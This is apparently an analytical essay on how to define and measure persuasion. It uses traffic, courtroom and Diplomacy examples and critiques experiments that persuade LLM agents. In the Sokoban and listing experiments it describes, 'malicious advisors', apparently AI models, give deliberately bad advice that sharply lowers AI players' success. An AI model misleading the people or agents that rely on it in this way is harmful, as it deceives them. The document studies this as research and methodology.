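A threat also changes the recipient's mind, so the mind view can't easily separate threats from persuasion. Suppose the passenger tells the commuter that if she takes the bridge, he will spend the evening telling her mother about her driving. She would give up 15 minutes to avoid this, so the bridge now counts as 40p + 15 minutes, against 10 for the tunnel. With p still at 0.05, that makes 17 minutes, so she takes the tunnel. Her belief about the bridge hasn't changed, but she now has a belief about what the passenger will do, and the threat wouldn't work without it. A definition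 that asks only for some change in mental state, produced on purpose by a message, would count the threat as persuasion.

O'Keefe's freedom condition is needed here. Worthington gives the borderline case of a tenant who tells her roommate to lend her a textbook or be evicted. It is borderline because it isn't clear how free the roommate is to refuse. McKenna also uses the condition to separate persuasion from coercion, indoctrination and manipulation, but says he has no theory of freedom to offer. Perloff's version refers to "an atmosphere of free choice", which the textbook chapter *A Definition of Persuasion* explains as the recipient being able to choose not to believe or act. This explanation suits actions better than beliefs. A driver who has just seen a photograph of the bridge with a barrier across it can still drive there, but she can't simply choose to believe the bridge is open.

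Ordinary judgements of freedom and pressure don't settle the matter either. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 people in the UK to rate 42 techniques for influencing someone in conversation. The participants rated persuasive techniques as low in harm and covert about the speaker's aims, and manipulative or coercive ones as high in harm and overt, though some techniques fitted both groups. The researchers had expected people to see the persuasive techniques as the most open and the manipulative or coercive ones as the most covert. The ratings make sense for threats, which have to be understood to work, whereas a friendly manner can hide what the speaker wants.

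Economists use a sharper condition that the action view can borrow. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) studies how one person can get another to change her action when he can affect only what she knows. He may not pay her or otherwise alter the consequences of her choices. So the passenger may tell the commuter about a queue on the bridge, but he may not threaten to cause one. An observer applying this condition has to find out whether the persuader controls the consequence he is talking about, which doesn't require reading the commuter's mind. This can still be difficult, because a threat can be worded as a piece of information. In Austin's other example of persuading by menace, a man gently mentions that his hearer's aged parents are still in the Third Reich.

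Alternatively, a defender of the action view can accept that threats persuade. Miller leaned toward this position, according to Knowt's *Notes on Persuasion*, a set of study notes on his chapter. He contrasted persuasion, which works through symbols, with coercion by guns or economic sanctions, but held that much persuasive talk is "indirectly coercive" because it depends on credible threats and promises. He thought that in real conflicts, the power to reward and punish mostly determines whose messages have more impact. If he was right, a definition that excluded every message backed by such power would exclude much of politics.

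Bribes meet the freedom condition more easily than threats do. If the passenger offers the commuter ten pounds to take the tunnel, she can refuse and be no worse off than before. Suppose the money is worth 9 minutes to her. It reduces the tunnel's disadvantage from 10 minutes to 1, which is less than the 2 minutes she expects to lose on the bridge, so she takes the tunnel with her belief about the closure unchanged. Kamenica and Gentzkow's condition excludes both the bribe and the threat, but it also excludes a shop's advertisement for its own half-price sale, which someone who studies advertising might want to keep. That researcher could count the sale advertisement as influence through a message and reserve "persuasion" for advertisements that describe the goods, as long as she says which she has measured.

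Orders cause a different problem. A printer prints when it receives a print command and would otherwise have sat idle, so by the bare action definition the command persuaded the printer. Almost nobody wants to say this. Requiring a recipient that can weigh reasons for and against the action would exclude the printer but not soldiers, and a sergeant who shouts "Halt!" hasn't persuaded them of anything. Austin noticed that "I ordered him and he obeyed" differs from "I got him to obey". The second phrase suggests that the speaker used some further means, such as inducements or personal pressure.

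The action view might therefore require the message to offer some consideration in favour of a* besides the fact that the speaker wants it. This would exclude the sergeant and the printer, and also a bare "please", which often works. A researcher who only wants to know who controls a recipient's conduct may prefer to include orders and call the whole category influence.

### A misheard word and a flat tyre

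Suppose the passenger says "The bridge is closed" and the driver mishears it as "The fridge is closed". This reminds her that she is out of milk, and she takes the tunnel because the shop is on that side. The passenger hasn't persuaded her to take the tunnel in any ordinary sense, even though he urged and intended her action, she would not have done it if he had kept quiet, and his words changed her mental state.

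The mind view can exclude this by requiring the change of mind that the message was meant to produce. The action view could require the recipient to understand what the speaker said. Austin similarly holds that a speaker hasn't warned an audience that didn't hear him or took his words in the wrong sense. But understanding is a mental state, so a strict defender of the action view might prefer to consider a paraphrase. If the passenger had said "They've shut the crossing", the driver would have gone over the bridge as usual. A message that works by its meaning should usually have the same effect when paraphrased, and a researcher can test this by watching what recipients do.

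The opposite problem arises when the message changes the belief as intended but doesn't change the action. The driver hears correctly, believes the news, and decides to take the tunnel, but she gets a flat tyre before she reaches the turning. She would have spent the morning at the roadside with or without the message, so A(m) and A(0) are the same. On the mind view, the passenger persuaded her before the tyre went flat. A defender of the action view can reply that the definition should compare what she would do if she reached the turning. This gives the right answer, but it replaces an observable action with a disposition that nobody saw her act on. The defender can also insist that a measure of conduct should count nothing here. That is sensible if the aim is to measure traffic, but it is an odd description of a driver who believed the message and decided to change her route.

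### Actions that change because beliefs do

We can join the two views by requiring a change of belief and a change of action, with the first producing the second. Write A(m, b) for what the recipient would do if she heard message m and held belief b. A message then persuades her to do a* if she would not do a* without it and

A(m, b(m)) = a* and A(m, b(0)) ≠ a*.

The second condition describes a recipient who hears the message but doesn't change her beliefs. Of the four commuters, only the convinced one passes, since she would have stayed on her usual route if her beliefs hadn't changed. The obliging one would still have turned off, and the message didn't change the route of the other two.

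Threats show that b can't cover every belief. The threat passes the test if b includes what the commuter thinks the passenger will do to her. If b includes only her beliefs about things the passenger doesn't control, the threat fails, and so do the bribe and the order.

Two further cases are problems for the formula. In the first, a commuter believes her passenger's claim that the bridge is closed, but she is so keen to please that she would have taken the tunnel anyway. Either her belief or her politeness would have been enough to change her route, so the formula doesn't count her as persuaded, even though the passenger seems to have persuaded her. In the second, a commuter believes the news and is so flustered that she misses the turning for the bridge and ends up in the tunnel by mistake. The formula counts her as persuaded, because she would not have missed the turning without the new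 belief.

Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas's definition of rational persuasion, which McKenna quotes, deals with cases like the flustered commuter. It requires the recipient to adopt the new attitude because she recognises the reasons that the persuader gave. McKenna gives the example of someone who hears a case for higher taxes, does her own research, and comes to support higher taxes because of what she finds. The speaker started the process, but his reasons didn't convince her. Under the same condition, the commuter must choose the tunnel because the closure makes it the better route. McKenna thinks a persuader can give reasons without stating them. For example, a film of a factory farm with hardly any narration may still give viewers reasons to think the farming is wrong.

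The joined version does not cover the case of the reader and the fall of Rome. It is best understood as an account of persuading someone to do something, while the mind view applies to persuading someone that something is true. A conviction in court shows how much these two kinds of persuasion can differ.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants only to reach the right verdict and minds a wrongful conviction as much as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she has no preference, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she convicts.) She and the prosecutor both initially put the probability at 0.3, so without further information she always acquits.

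The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. He must by law report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation and why. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty, but he can win more convictions with a less accurate one.

Let the investigation always report "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and let x be the probability that it reports "guilty" for an innocent one. After that report, Bayes's rule puts the judge's probability of guilt at

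0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

The judge convicts if this probability is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7x ≤ 0.3, or x ≤ 3/7. The prosecutor wants as many "guilty" reports as possible, so he sets x at 3/7. The chance of a "guilty" report is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The remaining 40% of reports are "innocent", and the judge can be certain these are correct.

Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts 60, of whom 30 are innocent. She knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty, and nobody has lied to her. No honest investigation could produce more than 60 convictions, because the probability of guilt she assigns must average 0.3 across defendants and she convicts only when it is at least 0.5. She can therefore convict at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a prosecutor who was free to conceal or misstate his results could not win more convictions from such a judge.

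Her beliefs average 0.3 because a rational judge can't expect evidence to move her in a particular direction. If she could, she should have moved already. Here the average is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

If a researcher asked the judge for her probability of guilt in each case and averaged the answers, the average would be the same no matter how the prosecutor had investigated. The last column below gives the average distance her belief moves from 0.3, in either direction.

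| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Average belief in guilt | Average size of the change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fully accurate | 30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Prosecutor's best | 60 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The prosecutor changes 60 verdicts, but the judge's average belief stays the same. The size of the change in her beliefs isn't a good guide either, since the accurate investigation moves them further and produces half as many convictions. As with the commuters, her action depends on whether her belief reaches the threshold.

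The mind view survives this argument, which counts only against averaging the judge's beliefs across cases. Her belief changed in all 100 cases, and she convicted in 60 of them because her belief in the defendant's guilt rose. The joined version therefore counts all 60 as persuasion, as the action definition does. But after a "guilty" report she thinks the defendant is as likely to be innocent as guilty, so the prosecutor has persuaded her to convict without persuading her that anyone is guilty. The joined version should therefore require only a change in her degree of belief, rather than an outright belief that the defendant is guilty.

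The result depends heavily on the judge's threshold. Suppose she thinks wrongful convictions are worse than wrongful acquittals and convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.75. The prosecutor can then get a conviction rate of 0.3/0.75, or 40%, if he designs the investigation for that threshold. If he wrongly assumes that 0.5 is enough, she ends up with the same beliefs as in the first example but convicts nobody. In Robertson's fuller model, the judge feels the loss from a wrongful conviction more strongly than the gain from a just verdict. The prosecutor still benefits even when her aversion is extreme, provided that he doesn't underestimate it.

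When an action varies smoothly with belief, new information can move it in the opposite direction from the one the persuader wants. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara describe a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy and can run an experiment to inform him about it. The bureaucrat's effort rises with his expectation about the policy, but by less and less. Suppose his effort is the square root of his expectation, which starts at 0.25, so his effort starts at 0.5. An experiment that is equally likely to move his expectation to 0 or to 0.5 keeps the average expectation at 0.25 but lowers his average effort to about 0.35. If he and the politician start with the same beliefs, no experiment can raise his average effort.

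Average belief can move when the parties start from different beliefs. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, roughly, each party then expects better evidence to bring the other's belief closer to his own starting belief. If the prosecutor thinks that 60 of the 100 defendants are guilty, he expects a fully accurate investigation to raise the judge's average belief from 0.3 to 0.6, while she expects it to stay at 0.3. Average belief can also move in an experiment where researchers give everyone in one group the same case for one side. Those recipients are like a judge who sees only the "guilty" reports and has a belief of 0.5 after each one.

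## What the action should be compared with

On either view of persuasion, a researcher has to say what the recipient would have done or thought without the message. Nobody can observe that, so researchers use something observable instead. They can ask the recipient what she plans to do before she gets the message, or they can observe similar people who get either no message or a control message, which is a neutral text or conversation of about the same length as the persuasive one.

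For the commuter, these baselines are the route she names at her front door, the route she would take with a silent passenger, and the route she would take with a passenger who chats about football. A warning about the bridge can look effective compared with one baseline and useless compared with another.

### Plans that change by themselves

An action can be compared with what the person planned to do before receiving the message. In their Diplomacy games, Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a suggested move as persuasion if it appeared in the recipient's final orders but not in her earlier plan. Because the plan and the action come from the same person on the same day, differences between people can't distort the comparison. Researchers can also judge each message separately instead of averaging over many.

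A plan is only a forecast, and a person may change it before she hears the message. Suppose a commuter leaves home planning to take the bridge, then remembers a parcel she has to deal with and heads for the tunnel instead. If her passenger then warns her about the bridge, comparing her action with her original plan would wrongly suggest that his warning persuaded her.

A player's plan in Diplomacy has plenty of time to change, because each turn allows ten minutes of negotiation in which any of the other six players may send messages. Suppose Germany plans to send its fleet to the North Sea. England suggests Sweden instead, and Germany ignores the idea. Then Russia mentions that it is leaving Sweden alone this turn, so Germany sends the fleet to Sweden. England scores 1 for persuasion, and Russia scores 0 because it suggested nothing. If France had also suggested Sweden, France and England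 would each score 1 for the same move.

The rule can also miss persuasion. Suppose Germany planned to move a fleet to Sweden, France talked it out of the move, and England then persuaded it to go after all. Without England's message the fleet would have gone elsewhere, but England scores 0 because Sweden was in the original plan.

The published success rates don't show how common these errors were. A researcher could roughly estimate this by finding similar turns in which nobody suggested the move and counting how often the final orders included it when the plan hadn't.

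Some recipients' plans may also be firmer than others'. The human players entered their plans knowing that ten minutes of talk would follow, and some may not have thought hard about them. If their plans were more provisional than Cicero's, people would look easier to persuade than Cicero even if messages affected both equally. This weakens any comparison between human persuaders' success rates with people (21.1%) and with Cicero (8.6%).

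Comparing two persuaders who addressed the same kind of recipient is safer. If 5 percentage points of each success rate with human recipients came from changes the recipients would have made anyway, the human persuaders' rate would fall from 21.1% to 16.1% and Cicero's from 10.9% to 5.9%. The human rate would then be nearly three times Cicero's instead of about twice, so the finding that people out-persuaded Cicero would still hold.

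### Silence or football

Comparing the warning with silence measures every effect of the passenger's speaking, including those of the news about the bridge, the interruption, and the effort of listening. This is often the right measure for someone deciding whether to send a message at all. A campaign manager who wants to know whether leaflets raise turnout may not care whether voters followed the argument or only noticed that there was an election.

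A researcher who wants to know whether the argument worked does care, and a control message helps because it holds the length and the interruption roughly constant. The trouble is that neutral text can affect behaviour as well. Let Y be any measure of what the recipient does, with m for the persuasive message, c for the control and 0 for no message. Then

Y(m) − Y(0) = [Y(m) − Y(c)] + [Y(c) − Y(0)].

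The total effect of sending the message is the effect of its persuasive content compared with neutral content, plus the effect of receiving the neutral text. If the second effect is large, the first can't be used as an estimate of the total, and may even have a different sign.

### Opinions that changed without an argument

An experiment with AI agents shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tried to change an agent's opinion on one subject and then gave it work on another. For example, the agent might read an argument about university tenure and then have to write code.

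The agent first chose between two opposing claims, such as keeping tenure as it is or reforming it. It then received nothing, a neutral text, or one persuasive sentence arguing for the claim it had rejected. Another language model wrote that sentence in at most 28 words, using one of five tactics, such as citing an authority or stressing urgency.

After either text, the agent also went through three commitment steps. It said whether it agreed with the target claim, restated the stance in its own words, and gave one consideration it would apply if the subject came up again. It then answered the original question again, and once more at the end. A change counted as lasting if the agent had switched sides by its second answer and was still on the new side in its final answer.

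A separate test measured only opinions, with eight unrelated questions before the final probe. The figures below are averages over six system prompts that gave the agent slightly different styles.

| Model | Lasting change, no persuasion tactic | Lasting change, most effective tactic |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 52% | 71% |
| mistral-nemo-12b | 33% | 46% |
| llama-3.1-8b | 87% | 81% |

In the paper's main table, 86.73% of llama-3.1-8b's trials without a tactic ended in a lasting change, which is more than under any of the five tactics. Without that comparison, the last column would suggest that llama-3.1-8b was the easiest of the three models to persuade. For the other two models, the best tactic added 19 and 13 percentage points to rates that were already substantial.

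Jeong and colleagues don't print the prompt for the trials without a tactic, so it isn't entirely clear what the agents read. An appendix describes these trials as neutral conditions. If they followed the procedure for neutral text, the agents still went through the commitment steps. If an agreeable model has to say whether it accepts the claim it just rejected, then restate a stance and apply it, it might well change sides without reading any argument.

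Random answering is a poor explanation for llama-3.1-8b's results. If the model had chosen between two answers with equal odds at each probe, about a quarter of trials would have shown a lasting change and another quarter a change that faded by the end, but fewer than 1% showed a change that faded. Something in the procedure seems to have changed the model's answers reliably, and the commitment steps are an obvious possible cause. Running the same trials without those steps would test this.

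### What the neutral text did to later work

For the main experiment, the agents went on to one of two tasks. In the coding task, they wrote a function for a hard programming problem and revised it until it passed a set of tests. In the web task, they researched an assigned topic and wrote a summary, with instructions to open pages from at least five websites. Some average results were:

| Measure | No message | Neutral text | Persuasive text |
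|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, execution time | 83.1 s | 61.5 s | 95.9 s |
| Web research, domains visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Web research, searches | 2.51 | 2.47 | 3.13 |
| Coding, time spent coding | 21.4 s | 51.0 s | 25.2 s |

Compared with the neutral text, the persuasive text raised execution time on the web task by 56% and the number of domains visited by 16.3%. Compared with no message, it raised execution time by only 15%, and the number of domains fell by 2%, which could easily be chance. In seconds, the two brackets of the formula give

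12.7 = 34.4 − 21.7.

The neutral text made the agents faster than they were with no message, and this speedup accounts for nearly two thirds of the 34.4-second gap between the two texts.

In the coding task, the sign of the persuasive text's effect depends on the comparison. The persuasive text halved coding time compared with the neutral text but lengthened it by about 18% compared with no message, because the neutral text itself more than doubled coding time. The standard deviations across runs were larger than the averages, so the 18% may be due to chance.

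Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that extra context changes behaviour, so they use the neutral text as their main comparison. This comparison shows that persuasive and neutral text had different effects, but not that persuasion made the agents 56% slower than they would otherwise have been. Trying several neutral texts would show how much that figure depends on the wording of the control.

The later effects were also largely unrelated to whether an agent changed its opinion. On the web task, the 491 runs with a lasting change took 94.8 seconds on average, and the 259 without one took 97.9. The researchers also tested whether combinations of agent style and tactic with more opinion change had a larger difference in behaviour between the persuasive and neutral conditions. They found no reliable relationship for any coding or web measure, with p-values from 0.083 to 0.854.

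One explanation is that the text itself affected the agents' work, whatever they concluded about tenure. But the runs labelled "persuaded" also don't reliably show which agents were persuaded. All 750 runs used gpt-4.1-nano, and 491 of them (about 65%) ended in a lasting change. In the opinion test, the same model changed sides in 52% of trials without any tactic. The two experiments differ in other ways, so we can't subtract one rate from the other, but many of the 491 agents would probably have switched anyway. The researchers' measure of susceptibility has the same problem because it is the raw share of lasting changes. A real link between belief and later behaviour could be hard to find in such data.

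In a further experiment, the researchers told agents what they believed instead of trying to persuade them. The belief prompt told the agent that it believed a claim and should act consistently with that belief. The neutral prompt told the agent that it had seen the claim, had formed no belief about it, and should not let it influence the task. Agents given the belief prompt averaged 3.18 searches, 27% fewer than the 4.35 with the neutral prompt. But agents in the main experiment that received no message averaged 2.51, and against that baseline the belief-prompt average is 27% higher.

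### A recipient who acts partly at random

Even a well-chosen baseline can mislead if the researcher observes it only once. Suppose a self-driving car takes the tunnel with probability 0.6 whatever its passenger says. For each of 100 mornings, a researcher runs the car once with a silent passenger and once with a warning, and then compares the two runs. On average the results would be:

| | Tunnel after the warning | Bridge after the warning |
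|---|---|---|
| Tunnel after silence | 36 | 24 |
| Bridge after silence | 24 | 16 |

The car took the bridge after silence on 40 mornings, and on 24 of those it took the tunnel after the warning. The researcher therefore gets a persuasion rate of 24/40, or 0.6, for a message that did nothing. For any probability p, the calculation is

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

A recipient looks easier to persuade the more often she takes the urged action without the message. If the car took the tunnel 95% of the time, the apparent persuasion rate would be 0.95, but it would be based on only five mornings in a hundred.

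The table also includes 24 mornings on which the car took the tunnel without the warning and the bridge with it. These exactly offset the 24 apparent successes, but a researcher who counts only changes in the urged direction misses them.

### Nineteen puzzles on both sides

The Sokoban results from February 2026 seem to contain this error. Five language models each played ten puzzles, making 50 player-puzzle pairs. Robinson and colleagues define a malicious advisor's persuasion rate over only the pairs that the player solved alone, and a helpful advisor's rate over only the pairs that the player failed alone. The two denominators should therefore add up to at most 50.

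The appendix doesn't list the denominators, but the malicious rates all fit whole numbers out of 44, and the helpful rates all fit whole numbers out of 25, such as 19/25 for 0.760. These denominators add up to 69, so 19 pairs appear to count as both solved and unsolved.

A likely reason is that players sometimes solved a given puzzle and sometimes didn't. According to a chart caption, the unassisted results came from five trials and were rounded up. Rounding up would explain the 44, because a single success would make a puzzle count as solved, but it would leave only 6 unsolved pairs, not 25. The overlap would arise if z(A), the outcome when the player works alone, were instead an average over the five trials. Three successes would give a z(A) of 0.6, which is neither 0 nor 1, so the pair would pass the test z(A) ≠ ω for both kinds of advisor.

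If that is right, the players always solved 25 pairs, never solved 6, and had mixed results on 19. We can then work out how an advisor with no effect would have scored:

- Their published solo rates amount to 181 successes in 250 runs.
- The 25 pairs that they always solved account for 125 of those successes.
- The other 56 successes came from the 19 mixed pairs, which had 95 runs between them and therefore 39 failures.
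- A useless helpful advisor would score about 56/(25 × 5), or 0.45.
- A useless malicious advisor would score about 39/(44 × 5), or 0.18.

The malicious advisors' actual rates ranged from 0.432 to 0.727, well above 0.18, so the finding that bad advice harmed the players seems sound. Most of the helpful advisors also scored well above 0.45, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.520, which is 13 successes out of 25, compared with about 11 for an advisor with no effect. These benchmarks are rough, since a player that solved a puzzle five times out of five might still fail on the sixth.

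### Comparing rates

The solution is to run the recipient many times with the message and many times without it, and compare how often it takes the urged action. The car that ignores its passenger would take the tunnel in about 60% of runs either way, so the estimated effect would be close to zero.

How close to zero depends on the number of runs. If p₁ is the true rate with the message, p₀ the rate without it, and n the number of independent runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

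√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n].

If the action's rate is 0.6 in both conditions, the standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is 31 percentage points with 5 runs in each condition, 7 points with 100, and 2 points with 1,200. Five trials per puzzle are enough to detect that a player is inconsistent, but not to measure a modest effect of advice on that puzzle.

A later version of the study by Robinson and colleagues directly compares success rates with and without advice. They tested six newer models on the online listings, the code changes and a search for a safe download. Averaged over the three tasks, the models succeeded 71% of the time without advice, 31% with malicious advice and 91% with helpful advice. In a separate set of Sokoban games, malicious advice lowered the average success rate by 20 points and helpful advice raised it by 18.

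Small differences in these results could still be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the best listing 70% of the time alone and 60% of the time with helpful advice. Those rates are consistent with 21 successes in 30 runs and 6 in 10. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 18 points, so the 10-point drop is no reason to think the helpful advice hurt.

These comparisons use players without an advisor as the baseline, so the differences could include the effect of receiving any advice at all. Extra text alone can't explain the main result, because performance fell with the malicious advisor and rose with the helpful one. A neutral advisor would help show how much of each change came from the content of the messages.

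Researchers can also remove the randomness by making a model always choose its most probable output, but they then measure only whether a message changes which output is most probable. A message that raised the probability of taking the tunnel from 0.45 to 0.55 would change the route on every run, whereas one that raised it from 0.05 to 0.45 would never change it, despite having a much larger effect on the model's ordinary behaviour.

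## When the measured effect is a lower bound on influence

A message can bring a recipient close to taking an action without changing what she does. Researchers who measure only actions will miss this influence, so the effect they measure may be a lower bound, meaning that the true influence is at least that large. This can be a claim about one recipient, about how many people in a group changed what they did, or about the changes inside recipients that led to their actions. Each version holds under certain conditions, but a widely used measure of persuasion often doesn't meet them.

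### One recipient

If the action a recipient takes with the message, A(m), differs from the action she would have taken without it, A(0), then the message influenced her, because the two situations are defined to differ only in the message. If a researcher replaces A(0) with something else, such as an earlier plan or a single run of a program that acts partly at random, a difference alone doesn't show influence.

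However, an unchanged action doesn't show that the message had no influence. Suppose a commuter thinks the probability that the bridge is closed is 0.02, and will take the tunnel if it reaches 0.25. Her passenger mentions flashing lights on the far bank, which raises the probability to 0.20, so she keeps heading for the bridge. Then the radio reports heavy traffic near the river, which multiplies the odds of a closure by 1.5. This raises the probability to about 0.27, and she takes the tunnel. If she had heard only the radio, the probability would have risen to about 0.03, and she would have stayed on her route.

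As with reinforcement, a researcher who stopped watching before the radio report would record no effect. A researcher who watched the whole trip and asked about each message separately would find that both changed her route, because she would have taken the bridge if either had been missing. Both findings are correct, but we can't add the two effects because she changed her route only once.

The opposite happens when either of two messages would have been enough. Suppose the passenger tells her the bridge is closed, and there is a road sign 200 metres further on with the same news. She turns off because of the passenger, but if he had kept quiet, she would have turned off because of the sign. Removing either message alone would not change her route, so each has a measured effect of zero, although together they changed it.

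A message can also change what people do after the researcher has stopped measuring. A commuter who hears on Thursday that a bridge will close on Friday still drives over it on Thursday, so measurements that end that day would show no effect.

### A group

Suppose researchers toss a coin to decide which commuters hear a warning about the bridge. Of those who don't hear it, 40% take the tunnel, and of those who do, 55% take it. The groups are so large that we can ignore chance. We want to know what share of commuters the warning moved toward the tunnel.

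Let u be the share who take the tunnel only if they hear the warning, b the share who take it only if they don't, and k the share who take it either way. The people in b are cases of backlash. The experiment shows that

k + b = 0.40 and k + u = 0.55,

so u − b = 0.15. Since b can't be negative, u is at least 0.15. It can't be more than 0.55 either, because everyone in u takes the tunnel after the warning. Every value in between fits the results, as these three possibilities illustrate:

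| Share of commuters | No backlash | Some backlash | Most possible backlash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel either way (k) | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Tunnel only with the warning (u) | 15% | 25% | 55% |
| Tunnel only without the warning (b) | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Bridge either way | 45% | 35% | 5% |
| Persuasion rate (u/0.60) | 25% | 42% | 92% |

The persuasion rate divides u by 0.60 because 60% of commuters would not have taken the tunnel without the warning. In the last column, the warning changed the route of 95% of commuters, but tunnel use rose by only 15 percentage points.

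Jun and Lee prove the general result. If p₁ is the share who act with the message and p₀ the share who act without it, the persuasion rate lies between

max[0, (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀)] and min[p₁/(1 − p₀), 1].

These are the narrowest limits the two shares allow. A bigger experiment would measure the 40% and the 55% more precisely, but the persuasion rate could still be anything from 25% to 92%, because nobody makes the same trip both with and without the warning.

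If the message lowers the share of people who act, the lower limit on the share it persuaded to act is zero. Suppose tunnel use had fallen from 40% to 30% of commuters. The warning would have persuaded at least 10% of commuters not to take the tunnel, but it could also have persuaded as many as 30% to take it.

The persuasion rate is exactly 25% only if b is zero, which Jun and Lee call the no-backlash assumption. They show how it could hold in a model much like the commuter's, where each person acts once her belief passes her own threshold. If the message never lowers anyone's belief, it can't move anyone away from the urged action. The assumption is plausible for a warning that everyone trusts at least a little. It fails if some commuters think the passenger usually says the opposite of the truth, or if they take the bridge because they resent being told how to drive. In *Persuasion Effects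 in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025), Jun and Lee similarly suggest that an overly forceful or manipulative message may provoke resistance.

Researchers can sometimes narrow the range by splitting the group. Suppose they ask 100 commuters beforehand whether they trust the source of the warning, and 50 do. Among those 50, 20 would take the tunnel without the warning and 40 with it. Among the other 50, the number would fall from 20 to 15. The totals are still 40 and 55, but we now know that the warning persuaded at least 20 people to take the tunnel, so the persuasion rate is at least 20/60, or 33%. The warning can have persuaded at most 30 of the trusting commuters and 15 of the others, so the rate is at most 45/60, or 75%.

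### Arguments that lost support

Bonomi (2026), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, found a case where the no-backlash assumption fails. In the main experiment, US adults read an argument for or against joining a Pacific trade agreement, the CPTPP. Some read it alone, some read it with a statement about abortion from the same speaker, and a control group read nothing. Bonomi had already asked respondents for their views on abortion, and chose the messages at random. Compared with the control group, support for the agreement changed as follows:

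| Trade argument | Speaker agreed with respondent on abortion | Speaker disagreed with respondent on abortion |
|---|---|---|
| For the agreement | +4.4 points | −10.9 points |
| Against the agreement | −48.3 points | −27.5 points |

Among respondents who disagreed with the speaker about abortion, an argument for the agreement lowered support by 10.9 points compared with no argument. By the same arithmetic as for the commuters, the message must have turned at least 10.9% of these respondents from supporters into opponents (with a standard error of about 3 points). The argument against the agreement was much more effective, lowering support even among respondents who disagreed with the speaker, though by much less than among the others.

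A researcher who hadn't asked about abortion could easily have missed this. If the two groups who read the argument for the agreement were the same size, their combined support would have fallen by only about 3 points. So if average support doesn't fall, that is only weak evidence that nobody reacted against a message.

The respondents seem to have reacted to the speaker rather than to the subject of abortion. In a follow-up study with speakers described as non-partisan, adding a pro-life statement reduced the trade argument's effect by 11.3 points among pro-choice respondents. The reduction disappeared when Bonomi attributed the two statements to different speakers. A separate experiment paired a proposal for tax reform with support for a ban on transgender adoptions. Among people who opposed the ban, the pairing lowered support for the reform by about 8 points compared with the tax proposal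 alone.

All these results concern stated support. A respondent can oppose a trade agreement on a questionnaire because the speaker annoyed her, without any consequences for herself. She might be less willing to change her vote or pay more for something for the same reason. The experiments show that messages can produce backlash in stated opinions, but not how common backlash is in people's actions.

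### Starting from the people who acted

The persuasion rate starts with people who would not have acted without the message. In a paper on measuring persuasion when a message reaches different groups at different times, Jun and Lee call this the forward rate. They also define a backward rate, which starts with people who acted after receiving the message and asks what share of them would not have acted without it. Both rates are for people who received the message. With no backlash, they are

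forward = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

backward = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁.

For the commuters, these rates are 25% and 27%, but the two can differ widely. If a charity's appeal raises the share of people who give from 1% to 3%, its forward rate is about 2% and its backward rate is 67%. The appeal persuaded very few of the people who would not otherwise have given, but two thirds of the donors gave because of it. If a campaign raises turnout from 90% to 95%, the forward rate is 50% and the backward rate is about 5%. The campaign persuaded half of the people who would have stayed at home, but most of those who voted would have done so anyway.

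A campaigner choosing between messages will usually care about the forward rate. The backward rate, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the "probability of necessity", is more useful to a court that wants to know whether a message was responsible for something people did.

If there is backlash, both formulas give lower bounds, as long as the message didn't reduce the share who acted. The commuters' backward rate could be anywhere from 27% to 100%. At 100%, nobody who took the tunnel after the warning would have taken it otherwise.

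### From the action to the recipient's state

The change in recipients' actions can also give a lower bound on how much a message changed their internal states. Suppose the message can affect a recipient's action only by changing her internal state, which includes her beliefs, wishes, mood and anything else that affects what she does. Then, measured in a suitable way, the action can't change by more than the state does. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a result in information theory.

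A suitable measure is the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If tunnel use is 40% without the warning and 55% with it, the distance between the two sets of action probabilities is 0.15.

Write P₀(s) for the probability of state s without the message, Pₘ(s) for its probability with the message, and K(a|s) for the probability that a recipient in state s takes action a. Since the message works only through the state, K is the same in both conditions. The message therefore changes the probability of action a by Σₛ [Pₘ(s) − P₀(s)] K(a|s). The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes, so

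½ Σₐ |Σₛ [Pₘ(s) − P₀(s)] K(a|s)|

≤ ½ Σₛ |Pₘ(s) − P₀(s)| Σₐ K(a|s)

= ½ Σₛ |Pₘ(s) − P₀(s)|.

The top line is the distance between the action probabilities, and the bottom line is the distance between the state probabilities. The inequality holds because the absolute value of a sum can't exceed the sum of the absolute values. The last step holds because the probabilities of all the actions available in a given state add up to 1.

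For example, suppose every commuter is either worried or calm. Worried commuters take the tunnel with probability 0.9 and calm ones with probability 0.1. For tunnel use to rise from 40% to 55%, the share of worried commuters must rise from 37.5% to about 56%. That is a shift of about 19 points in states but only 15 in actions, because worried commuters sometimes take the bridge and calm ones sometimes take the tunnel.

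The same principle applies to mutual information, which Lowe and colleagues used to measure how much an agent listens. A message can't share more information with an action than with the state that produces the action. In the earlier example of the self-driving car, the mutual information between the passenger's warnings and the car's route was about 0.133, so the mutual information between the warnings and the car's internal state must be at least that large.

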